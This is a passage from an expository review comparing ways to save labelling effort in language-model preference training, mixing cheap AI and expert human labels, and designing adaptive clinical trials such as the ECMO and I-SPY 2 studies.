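The study introduces two rules for selecting pairs, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs, making the rules at least 6 to 12 times as data-efficient. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a 1.5-fold gain.

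The established active rules, including double Thompson sampling, which did best in DeepMind's 2024 experiment, were worse than random selection for training the language model. The reason seems to be that DPO learns more from a good response paired with a bad one than from two good ones. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the winners that double Thompson sampling found averaged 4.86 and the losers 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for double reversed Thompson sampling.

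When one response is much better, the judge's label is easy to predict and so adds little information. DeltaQwen, the extreme case, never asks the judge. It assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it trained the best language model in the table. Much of the sixfold saving may therefore come from finding good training examples rather than from asking better questions. If people were providing the labels, a project might do well to skip many of those questions.

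But DeltaQwen was far worse than random selection for training reward models, and it also did badly with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did well with both once it had enough data.

Some of the reported gains are also less certain than they appear in the table. Much of the advantage in the language-model column comes from the general chat test. Without it, random selection gains 0.036 and double reversed Thompson sampling gains 0.083, still a clear difference. For reward models, a separate check with five random seeds gave averages of +0.277 and +0.282 for the two new rules, about the same as the single result of +0.278 for random selection. The settings may have differed between those runs, but the check casts doubt on the advantage for reward models.

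Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the settings of each active rule, a step random selection doesn't need. Repeating that search with human labels would use up some of the saving. The system generates 30 responses for every pair it labels, which the researchers say takes substantial computation.

### Why the studies can all be right

The three recent language-model studies asked different questions, so their headline results don't contradict one another.

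| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | The model in training | 30 other models | The model in training |
| Pairs the rule favours | Confident predictions on high-entropy prompts | Large likely gaps in quality | Disagreement in an ensemble |
| Training method | Online DPO | DPO on a finished dataset | Reward model and online reinforcement learning |
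| Source of labels | Reward models and GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Headline comparison | Random pairs, also online | Random pairs and other fixed rules | Random pairs, offline |
| Main result | No consistent gain | Up to 6 times fewer labels | More than 10 times fewer labels |

The baselines explain only part of the difference. DeepMind's tenfold figure includes the benefit of online updating, while Oh and colleagues used online updating for both methods, so their experiment measures only the benefit of choosing pairs. But DeepMind's chosen pairs also beat random ones when both were used with online updating.

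The training method probably matters too. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, with the same kind of pairs, infomax was clearly worse than random selection for DPO but about as good for reward models. DeepMind trains a reward model, and a close comparison can improve that model's scores for many other responses, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the two responses compared. However, nobody has tested DeepMind's selection rule with both training methods under otherwise equal conditions.

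The effect of the uncertainty estimate is also untested. Unlike a single policy's predictions, an ensemble can at least roughly separate uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to two responses being equally good. Replacing Oh and colleagues' rule with DeepMind's ensemble would show how much this matters. An ensemble alone isn't enough, since infomax used one and still did worse than random selection under DPO. Yang and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models. They say that researchers adopted these methods without thorough comparison and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

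The range of responses could matter just as much. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a selection rule has very different answers to choose from. Sixteen responses from one model will usually be more alike. None of the three studies compares these two sources of responses while holding everything else fixed.

Different models may also need different pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each training pair improved a model's performance on separate validation data, and found that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. This makes it less surprising that a rule works for one model and fails for another, though it doesn't explain these results.

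Finally, all three studies used AI labels, so none of them shows which selection rule would work best with people. The kind of AI label also differed. DeepMind's noisy simulator often picks the response with the lower score, while the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always prefers the one with the higher average score. Noise could make comparisons between closely scored responses less useful and so favor pairs with a large gap, but no study has varied the noise while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

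### When the training budget pays for selection

Selection can also fail because it uses computing time that could have gone into training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, studied this problem for fine-tuning on existing examples, where every example already has its answer. They look for the subset S of a dataset D that gives the best performance, subject to

cost of training on S + cost of scoring every example in D ≤ K

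K is the total computing budget. Scoring uses compute on every example in D, because the selector has to examine even the examples it rejects.

They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared random selection with four other methods. BM25 selects examples that share words with the target task, and Embed uses a small language model to select examples with similar meanings. The perplexity method measures how unlikely each example is under a language model. LESS calculates how training on each example would change the model, and selects examples whose effect would help with the target task.

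Perplexity and LESS always used a model with seven billion parameters to score data. Dividing the reported compute for selection by the compute for training on the full dataset of about 100 million tokens shows how much of the budget each method uses.

| Selector | Share of a full training pass, 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Embed | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
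| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

For the smallest model, LESS takes more computation than training once on all the data. It picks good examples, and it did best when Yin and Rush counted only the computation used for training. But when they also counted the computation used for selection, BM25 and Embed gave better results for the same total at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion parameters.

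Curves fitted to these results suggest that perplexity becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about 5 times as large as the model scoring the data, and LESS when it is about 10 times as large. These ratios are rough because there were no models between 13 and 70 billion parameters to test them on. A selector that needs a lot of compute can also be worthwhile if a project reuses its calculations. With a seven-billion-parameter selector, LESS caught up with the best low-compute methods after 10 target tasks and passed them at 20.

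Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, took this further by making the choice of examples depend on the training budget. Their method, CADS, adjusts which examples to use and how many, based on how well a model performs after a fixed amount of training.

In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 high-quality examples and 9,000 ordinary ones. The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better. The budget is the total number of examples the model trains on, counting repeats.

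| Training budget | High-quality examples only | All examples | CADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.01 |
| 20,000 | 8.02 | 8.01 | 7.92 |
| 30,000 | 8.21 | 7.90 | 7.85 |
| 50,000 | 8.87 | 7.77 | 7.77 |

Using only the high-quality examples worked better with a small budget, but with a large one the model would have repeated each of them 50 times, and using everything worked better. CADS matched the better of these simple options at small and large budgets and slightly beat it in between. In their survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the best subset depends on the task and the budget.

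But selecting examples with CADS also takes a lot of computation. According to the paper's formula, using it for a single training run takes more than five times as much computation as ordinary training. Wan and colleagues justify this by reusing the chosen examples across many runs. CADS would fail Yin and Rush's test if it were used for only one run.

### Why human labels can reverse the verdict

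When the answers already exist, leaving out an example saves only the cost of training on it. When a person still has to provide the answer, it also saves their time. The budget limit then becomes

training cost + scoring cost + h × number of answers ≤ K

where h is the price of one human answer. Suppose random selection needs 5,000 examples, and an expensive selector needs 2,500 but has to score 10,000 candidates. Let training on one example cost 1 unit and scoring one also cost 1 unit, which is about right for a gradient method that uses a scoring model as large as the one in training. A human answer costs 1,000 units, the low end of published estimates.

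| Cost in units | Random | Expensive selector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0 | 10,000 |
| Training | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| **Total if the answers exist** | **5,000** | **12,500** |
| Human answers | 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| **Total if people must answer** | **5,005,000** | **2,512,500** |

Using the selector multiplies the project's cost by two and a half when the answers already exist, but halves it when people have to provide them. At these prices, a data efficiency of just 1.002 would cover the cost of scoring.

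The best selectors for existing data can't always be used to choose new comparisons for people to judge. LESS needs an example's answer to calculate how training on it would change the model. For a new comparison, DPO would push the model in opposite directions depending on which response the person prefers. The selector would have to account for both outcomes or guess which one will occur, and it might then choose less well than it does with known answers.

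Expensive human labels can justify a slow selector only if it chooses better pairs than random selection does. In the six tests with GPT-5 judges, the pairs it chose produced lower win rates than the same number of random pairs. If that also happened with human labels, using the selector would waste more money as labels became more expensive.

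## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and expert judgments

The studies so far varied which questions to ask, but not who answers them. Expert judgments cost far more than AI ones. With $1,600, a project could buy 100 expert judgments at the $16 rate in *JudgmentBench*, at least 160,000 AI judgments, or a mix of the two.

### Three ways to spend a budget

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measures this tradeoff, pricing a correct label at $1 and a less reliable "weak" label at $0.10. These prices are fictitious, and the paper is aimed at tasks where a good label costs far more than $1.

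Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no classification tasks, first with weak labels until it stopped improving, and then with a separate set of correct labels. The weak labels came from a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the correct ones came from the answer keys of existing datasets. Mallen and Belrose tried many ways of splitting each budget between weak and correct labels, and found three regimes.

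| Budget | Best split | What the money could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 | All weak | 640 weak labels or 64 correct ones |
| $256 to $512 | A mixture | 2,560 to 5,120 weak labels or 256 to 512 correct ones |
| $1,024 or more | All correct | At least 10,240 weak labels or 1,024 correct ones |

With a very small budget, several hundred weak labels help the model more than the few dozen correct ones the same money would buy. After a few thousand weak labels, the model has learned most of what it can from them, and a correct label becomes worth paying ten times as much for as a weak one. With a thousand correct labels, the model can learn the task from those alone. When the weak labels came from a better model, they were more useful on their own, and combining them with correct labels helped less.

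### What $257 buys

The next table shows accuracy at four budgets, averaged over three tasks.

| Method | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then correct ones | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, with correct labels for the most uncertain items | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Weak, then correct, with two labelled examples in each prompt | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Share of labels that are weak (first method) | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

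The last row gives the weak labels' share of all labels, not of the money spent. At $257, a 90% share means about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 correct ones for $135, so the money is split almost evenly. Because the 90% is rounded, the weak labels' share of the money could be from about 36% to 66%. At $1,025, the best split still includes 30% weak labels, but they take only about 4% of the money, so this split is roughly consistent with the all-correct regime.

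The second method is a form of active learning. After the model is trained on the weak labels, experts label the items where its prediction is closest to 50%. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Interpolating between the budgets in the table suggests that the first method would need about $450 to reach 79%, so choosing the items saves roughly 190 correct labels, which would be about $3,000 at $16 each.

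However, the experts can't start until the first stage of training has finished, which adds a round. On these figures, the extra round is worthwhile only if the delay costs the project less than about $3,000. The gain is also no larger than the variation between training runs, and it didn't appear at any other budget in the table. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt gave a larger gain at $65, with no extra round.

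These results may not carry over to human annotators, because a small model's mistakes could differ from those of a hurried person. The small model also learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, which would cost $8,000 at the study's prices. Leaving out this cost makes sense if the model only stands in for a cheap annotator, but a project that trained its own cheap labeller would have to pay it. The thresholds also depend on the model being trained, since larger models needed fewer labels.

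### Asking people about the AI's likely mistakes

Another approach is to have an AI model label everything and pay people to check only the doubtful cases. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two datasets of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices.
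3. For each pair, the system subtracts the reward model's score for the losing response from its score for the winner. A low or negative result suggests that GPT-4o chose wrongly.
4. People label some of these suspicious pairs. If the result is strongly negative, the system simply reverses GPT-4o's choice without asking anyone.
5. The reward model trains again on the human answers, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The system then goes back to step 3.

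People labelled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of those in TL;DR. Accuracy at predicting human choices on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. Labelling 100,000 pairs with AI at one cent each, and 6% of them with people at $0.50 each, would cost $4,000, compared with $50,000 for having people label every pair.

The same number of human labels on random pairs gained very little. GPT-4o was already right about three quarters of the time, so checking a random 6% would correct only about 1.5% of the labels. Even if every suspicious pair were mislabelled, checking 6% of the dataset could directly correct only 6% of the labels, so much of the 15-point gain on HH-RLHF must have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human answers nor filtered out doubtful AI labels, five rounds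 of human labelling raised accuracy by about one point.

They also used DPO to train language models on each set of labels. This table gives the trained models' win rates against the model before that training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
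| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think the targeted method beat full human labelling because it dropped noisy labels. That is plausible, although Claude judged the final models and people might have judged them differently. Collecting the human labels over several rounds instead of all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points, but very small batches showed no clear advantage over larger ones. They therefore recommend about two batches.

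### Fact-checking with people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used an AI rater's confidence to decide what people should check. The rater searched the web and judged whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, the team used the majority vote of human raters instead.

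This sent 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 15%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 80.6% for people alone and 89.3% for the combination. The combination beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points because the 10.8-point improvement applied to just 15% of the sentences. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences. When people could see the web evidence the AI had found, the combination reached 91.3%.

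The saving in human time was smaller than the share of sentences suggests. People rated about 25 sentences an hour when they covered the whole set, but only about 15 an hour in a later test on low-confidence sentences with evidence. At those speeds, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence would take about 420 hours for the full set and 104 hours for the 280 sentences, so people would spend 25% of the time checking 15% of the sentences.

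The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and more than half of those (about 125) never reached a person because its confidence was above the threshold. Perfect human answers on the 280 sentences that did reach a person would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

### When routing doesn't help

Later tests covered a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items from several domains. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from safety tasks, including spotting lies, biased answers and dangerous plans. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that both people and AI models often got wrong.

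The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a router that always chose the correct source when either was right would have reached 78.0%. But when Shi and colleagues tested actual routers on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, even though they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results.

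A router has to switch to the human answer on the 12.7% of items where it should, without also switching on the 15.5% where only Sonnet was right. The confidence scores weren't good enough for that. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer from the same model, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Google's Gemini's 68%, where chance would give 50%. The fact-checking AI was better suited to routing because its confidence tracked its accuracy well and people clearly beat it on the sentences it was unsure about. A project should therefore test for both conditions on a small sample with known answers before relying on a router.

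### A few hundred expert labels at Google

Experts can also replace crowdworkers instead of correcting an AI. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains models to detect ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large number of ads, and the system groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one, the system finds the most similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. About 60% of the expert labels are used for training and the rest for testing. The process repeats until the model stops improving, which took five or six rounds.

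The researchers measured agreement between model and experts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 95% of the ads in the crowdsourced data were harmless, so labellers could often agree by chance. Two people who each labelled 95% of ads harmless at random would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

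| Model and task | Kappa with 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa with chosen expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a lot, and the smaller one did equally well with far fewer labels. For the easier task, experts labelled about 650 ads, including those for testing, with two experts rating each ad, for a total of about 1,300 judgments. If crowd labels cost $0.50 each, 100,000 would cost $50,000, so the expert method would be cheaper if each expert judgment cost less than about $38. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the report gives no detailed results.

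The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from expertise, because the ads in the expert sets were also carefully chosen. About 40% of them broke the policy, compared with 5% in the crowd sets. Having experts label random ads, or crowdworkers label the chosen ones, would have separated these effects. The test ads also came from the same selection process as the expert training data, which may have favoured the models trained on that data. Krause and Chang add that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the kappa between experts is above about 0.8, which some tasks may never reach.

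### Choosing which annotator to ask

A project with several annotators can also choose a person for each question. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that give each annotator a reliability β and add it to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at high β they nearly always pick the higher-scoring output. Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely one answer lets us estimate the score difference, is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability above. This made-up example compares a crowdworker whose β is 0.5 to an expert whose β is 2.

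| Score difference | Information from the crowdworker | Information from the expert | Crowd answers that match one expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.3 |

If an expert costs ten times as much as a crowdworker, the project should ask the expert about the close pair and the crowdworker about the other two. On the last pair, the crowdworker's answer would be more informative even if both charged the same. The expert would almost certainly pick the better output whether it led by 3 points or 5, while the crowdworker's occasional mistakes help show how large the lead is.

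One recent method, dual active learning, chooses the question and the annotator together, and allows an annotator's reliability to vary by topic. A doctor might have a high β on medical questions and an ordinary one on poetry. Estimating these values also requires answers, preferably from several people on the same questions. The model also treats disagreement as unreliability, so someone with consistent but unusual tastes would get a low β and the system would stop sending them questions.

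### Experts who can only rule out an answer

For some questions, no single expert knows the whole answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease but not know what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. The project picks a specialist at random and asks whether theirs is the right answer. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If the AI is wrong, its answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options, from the specialist's random point of view, so it matches the one ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of "no" cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, then

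accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The calculation also triples any error in q, so it takes more answers to get a precise estimate. To match one full answer, the project needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

If the AI's accuracy is 70%, it takes 3.9 "no" answers from specialists to match one full answer when there are four options, and 12.4 when there are ten. In practice some specialists will say "yes", and counting those answers too lowers the four-option figure to about 2.25 specialist questions. Asking specialists then saves money if each question costs less than 44% of what a full answer costs. When nobody can give a full answer, specialist judgments may be the only ones available, whatever they cost.

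Yin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice benchmarks, including finance and medical questions, and used its accuracy estimates to choose between AI agent designs. The method depends on specialists being right when they rule something out. It estimates average accuracy, but a single "no" usually doesn't show whether the AI's answer to that question was right.

### Do more AI labels add information?

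One objection to buying many AI labels is that they repeat the same mistakes. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a model can still learn the right pattern from enough of them. But if they are wrong because the judge prefers longer answers, adding labels will strengthen that preference in the model.

The safety study measured how much errors overlap. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and an AI model. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments is worth about as much as averaging

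n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.60, two AI judges are worth 1.25 independent judges, ten are worth 1.56, and no number is worth more than 1.67. Adding a human majority vote to one AI judge gives 1.42, so it helps more than adding nine more AI judges gives per judgment, though not more in total. Repeated answers from a single model would probably overlap even more than answers from two companies' models.

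The RLTHF experiments support the objection. Over five rounds without any human labels, the system's accuracy on both datasets stayed close to 75%. This fits Makrehchi's view in *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025) that AI labels amplify a small core of human ones but can't replace it. AI labels are still useful, however. Weak labels were the best use of Mallen and Belrose's smallest budgets, and in RLTHF they provided most of the training data once people had corrected some of the mistakes.

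Human labels can also repeat the AI's errors when labellers see its answers. In the safety study, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers suggested by Sonnet, their accuracy on those items fell to 20.6%. A project that pays people to catch an AI's mistakes should therefore be careful about showing them its answers.

Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, without reducing it where the AI was wrong. As the raters gained experience, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the evidence made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence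 made them less accurate.

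## Clinical trials that adapt at planned looks

A clinical trial also collects answers one person at a time, but each answer is a patient's outcome and may take months to arrive. Traditional trials fix the number of patients in advance, split them evenly between the treatments and analyse the results once, at the end. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) calculate that such a trial of a blood-pressure drug needs about 190 patients per group, or 380 in total, for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 5 mmHg. Even if the drug is clearly working after 150 patients, the other 230 still enrol, and half of them don't get the drug.

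An adaptive trial can change in response to its results while it is still running. At each interim look, statisticians analyse the outcomes so far while patients continue to enrol. The trial may then stop early, recruit more patients than planned, drop a dose, restrict enrolment to a group that seems to benefit, or change the share of patients who get each treatment. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed with other regulators and industry, counts a trial as adaptive only if its protocol describes the possible changes before the trial starts, so a change proposed after seeing surprising results doesn't qualify.

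### Why looks have to be planned

Statisticians often summarise the difference between two treatments as a z-score, which is the estimated difference divided by its standard error. If the treatments are equally good, a single analysis has a 5% chance of giving a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But if researchers look at the data five times at equal intervals and stop the trial whenever the z-score passes that threshold, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%. The chance with five looks is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier patients.

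Higher thresholds can bring the total back to 5%, but researchers have to plan the looks in order to set them. If researchers check the data whenever they are curious and stop when they like the result, nobody can work out how large the correction should be.

Two standard sets of thresholds date from the 1970s. Stuart Pocock proposed the same raised threshold at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The table gives the equivalent p-values in brackets.

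| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Both designs need a larger maximum number of patients than a trial with one analysis, but they usually stop before reaching it if the drug works. These are approximate figures for the blood-pressure trial, assuming the true improvement is 5 mmHg and keeping the 90% chance of detecting it.

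| Design | Maximum patients | Average patients | Chance of stopping at the first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 380 | 380 | None |
| Pocock, five looks | 459 | 260 | 21% |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 390 | 285 | 0.1% |

Pocock's design uses fewer patients on average, but a final z-score of 2.2, which would be a success in an ordinary trial, falls short of its threshold. O'Brien-Fleming adds only ten patients to the maximum and hardly changes the final threshold, so an existing plan needs little change to include it. If the drug has no effect, trials with either design usually run to the end unless the protocol also has a futility rule for stopping trials that are unlikely to succeed. The FDA's E20 draft recommends treating futility rules as guidelines, so that a committee can also weigh safety and other results.

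Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the results are unusually good. In the blood-pressure example, the average z-score at Pocock's first look is 1.59, but stopping there requires 2.41. If the trial stops at that look, its estimate of the drug's effect must therefore be at least 1.5 times the true size. For an O'Brien-Fleming trial that stops at its first look, the estimate would be at least three times the true size. Researchers can correct these estimates, and under E20, they should plan to do so. Stopping early also leaves less information about side effects, which limits how early a look can sensibly come.

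Normally, only an independent committee and the statisticians who prepare the results should see them at each look. If doctors learn that a drug is doing badly, they may enrol fewer or different patients. Even announcing a change to the trial can reveal the results, because someone who knows the rule for increasing the sample size can work backwards from the new size to the estimated effect.

### Does a Bayesian trial have to pay for looking?

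A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what researchers believe about the drug before the trial, and updates it with each outcome. The updated distribution, the posterior, depends on the data and not on how often anyone looked at them. Sokolova and colleagues consider this a major practical advantage, because O'Brien-Fleming thresholds can keep a trial going when early evidence favours one treatment.

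However, false positives still build up. If the prior treats all effect sizes as equally likely, declaring success when the probability of benefit exceeds 97.5% is the same as declaring it when z exceeds 1.96. Used at five looks, that rule would pass a useless drug about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. (This is half of 14% because it counts only errors in the drug's favour.) The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft guideline, says researchers can raise the required probability until simulated trials show an acceptable error rate, or use a sceptical prior, which gives little weight to very large effects and so raises the evidence needed early on.

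The disagreement is partly about which error matters. The 2.5% limit applies to how often useless drugs would pass. A posterior instead gives the probability that this particular drug works. If that is 98%, the chance that it doesn't is 2%, however many looks there were. But this holds only if the prior accurately summarizes the earlier evidence, and a company testing its own drug has a reason to choose an optimistic one.

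### ECMO: eleven babies in one group and one in the other

Adaptive randomization changes each patient's chance of getting a treatment as outcomes arrive. One of its best-known early uses was a University of Michigan trial, published in 1985, that tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) on newborns with failing lungs. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors expected most of the babies to die with conventional treatment and didn't want to assign half of them to it.

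The trial used a rule called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. For each baby, someone draws a ball at random, gives the baby that treatment and puts the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, it gains a ball for the other one.

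The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of getting conventional treatment, got it, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived. By the end of the trial, all 11 babies on ECMO had survived and the only baby on conventional treatment had died.

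Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was. Three reasonable calculations give very different answers for how surprising the result would be if the treatments were equally good, so that the second baby would have died on either.

| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ignore the urn, and treat the one baby on conventional treatment as equally likely to be any of the 12 | 8.3% |
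| Follow the urn, and count every allocation that gives all 11 survivors ECMO | 5.1% |
| Follow the urn, but consider only allocations in which exactly one baby gets conventional treatment | 62% |

The last figure is so high because, if the second baby had died on ECMO, the urn would have gained a conventional ball and later babies would have been less likely to get ECMO. So if only one baby got conventional treatment, that baby was quite likely to be the one who died.

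A Bayesian analysis looks more decisive. It gives a 98.9% probability that ECMO is better, assuming that every survival rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start for each treatment. Sokolova and colleagues report that the conclusion also holds for the other priors they tried, but they argue that priors like this one give too much weight to very large effects. Also, only one baby received conventional treatment, too few to estimate survival reliably, so a Bayesian analysis relies heavily on what doctors believed beforehand.

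A second trial, at Harvard, randomized evenly until four babies had died on one treatment, then gave all later babies the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, compared with one of 29 on ECMO. Whether ECMO was better remained controversial until a British trial of 185 babies, with ordinary randomization, found that 32% died in the ECMO group and 59% in the conventional group. The Michigan trial had correctly favored ECMO, but its allocation rule gave only one baby conventional treatment. This left so little to compare that the two later trials assigned another 102 babies to conventional treatment.

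### I-SPY 2: many drugs and several kinds of tumour

I-SPY 2, which began in 2010, uses adaptive randomization on a much larger scale. It tests drugs that women with high-risk early breast cancer take before surgery. The main outcome is complete response, which means that samples taken at surgery, about six months after treatment starts, contain no invasive cancer.

The trial divides tumours into eight subtypes using two receptors and a genetic test. About 20% of patients get the standard treatment, and the rest get one of the experimental drugs. Within each subtype, a drug gets more patients the more likely it is, based on the results so far, to beat the standard treatment. As a simplified example, suppose three drugs have probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% of being better for one subtype. Dividing the remaining 80% of patients in proportion gives the drugs 40%, 27% and 13%. In another subtype,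 the order might be reversed.

The protocol also has rules for when a drug leaves:

- It graduates if it has at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a later 300-patient trial, for at least one of ten groups of patients defined in advance.
- It is dropped for futility if that chance falls below 10% for every group.
- It can have at most about 120 patients.

The trial also uses MRI scans taken during treatment to predict the outcomes of patients who haven't yet had surgery, so that it can adjust the allocation without waiting six months.

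One of the first treatments to graduate added two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, to standard chemotherapy. The trial compared 72 patients who got the combination with 44 who got the standard treatment. For triple-negative tumours, which lack the receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, the estimated rate of complete response was 51% with the combination (uncertainty range 36–66%) and 26% without it (9–43%). The ranges are wide because so few patients were compared. The predicted chance of success in a later trial was 88%.

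BrighTNess, a later trial of 634 patients, tested the prediction. Complete responses occurred in 53% of patients given the combination and 31% of those given chemotherapy alone, so I-SPY 2 had estimated the gain quite well. But BrighTNess also had a group that got carboplatin without veliparib, and its rate was 58%. Carboplatin was apparently responsible for the improvement and veliparib added nothing. I-SPY 2 couldn't have detected this, because everyone in its experimental group got both drugs.

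Sokolova and colleagues count nine graduates among 23 groups tested. Graduation means only that a drug deserves a larger trial, so the veliparib result is a reason to keep screening and confirmation separate.

### The case for and against adaptive randomization

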